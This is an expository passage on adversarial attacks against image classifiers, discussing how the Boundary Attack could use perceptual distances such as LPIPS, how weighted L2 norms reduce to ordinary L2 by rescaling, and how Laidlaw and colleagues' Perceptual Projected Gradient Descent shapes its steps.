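An attacker can compute SSIM or LPIPS without querying the target, just as with the L2 norm. The Boundary Attack could therefore use either measure, keeping random steps that preserve the wrong label and bring the image closer to the original by that measure. But much of the attack's geometry would no longer apply. A step straight towards the original always shortens the L2 distance, but it may not reduce LPIPS, and the images at a given LPIPS distance do not form a sphere.

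A weighted L2 norm is much easier to use. For example, √(δ₁² + 4δ₂²) measures changes to two pixel values and counts the second change double. If the attacker doubles the scale of the second coordinate, this measure becomes the ordinary L2 norm, and an L2 attack can run on the rescaled values. The same method would work for a norm that weights spatial frequencies by human contrast sensitivity.

Over short distances, LPIPS behaves like a weighted norm. Laidlaw and colleagues use this in one of their attacks, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent. They write the LPIPS length of a small step δ as ‖Jδ‖₂, where the matrix J gives the effect of each pixel value on the scaled network outputs. For a given LPIPS length, the step that most increases the target's error has the direction

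(JᵀJ)⁻¹ · ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient of the target's error. In the example with two pixel values, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.25), which moves most of the change to the value that counts less.

The attacker can compute J from the LPIPS network, so only ∇f depends on the target. In principle, a label-only attacker could replace ∇f with HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate of it. But that estimate is very inaccurate on ImageNet photographs, and the formula would magnify any error in directions to which LPIPS is insensitive.

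At a given level of visibility, Laidlaw and colleagues' two LPIPS attacks were the most successful of the seven attacks, and the L2 attack was the strongest of the other five. Both LPIPS attacks used the target's gradients. Salamati and colleagues replaced the norm in a label-only attack, but they used people's choices instead of a formula.
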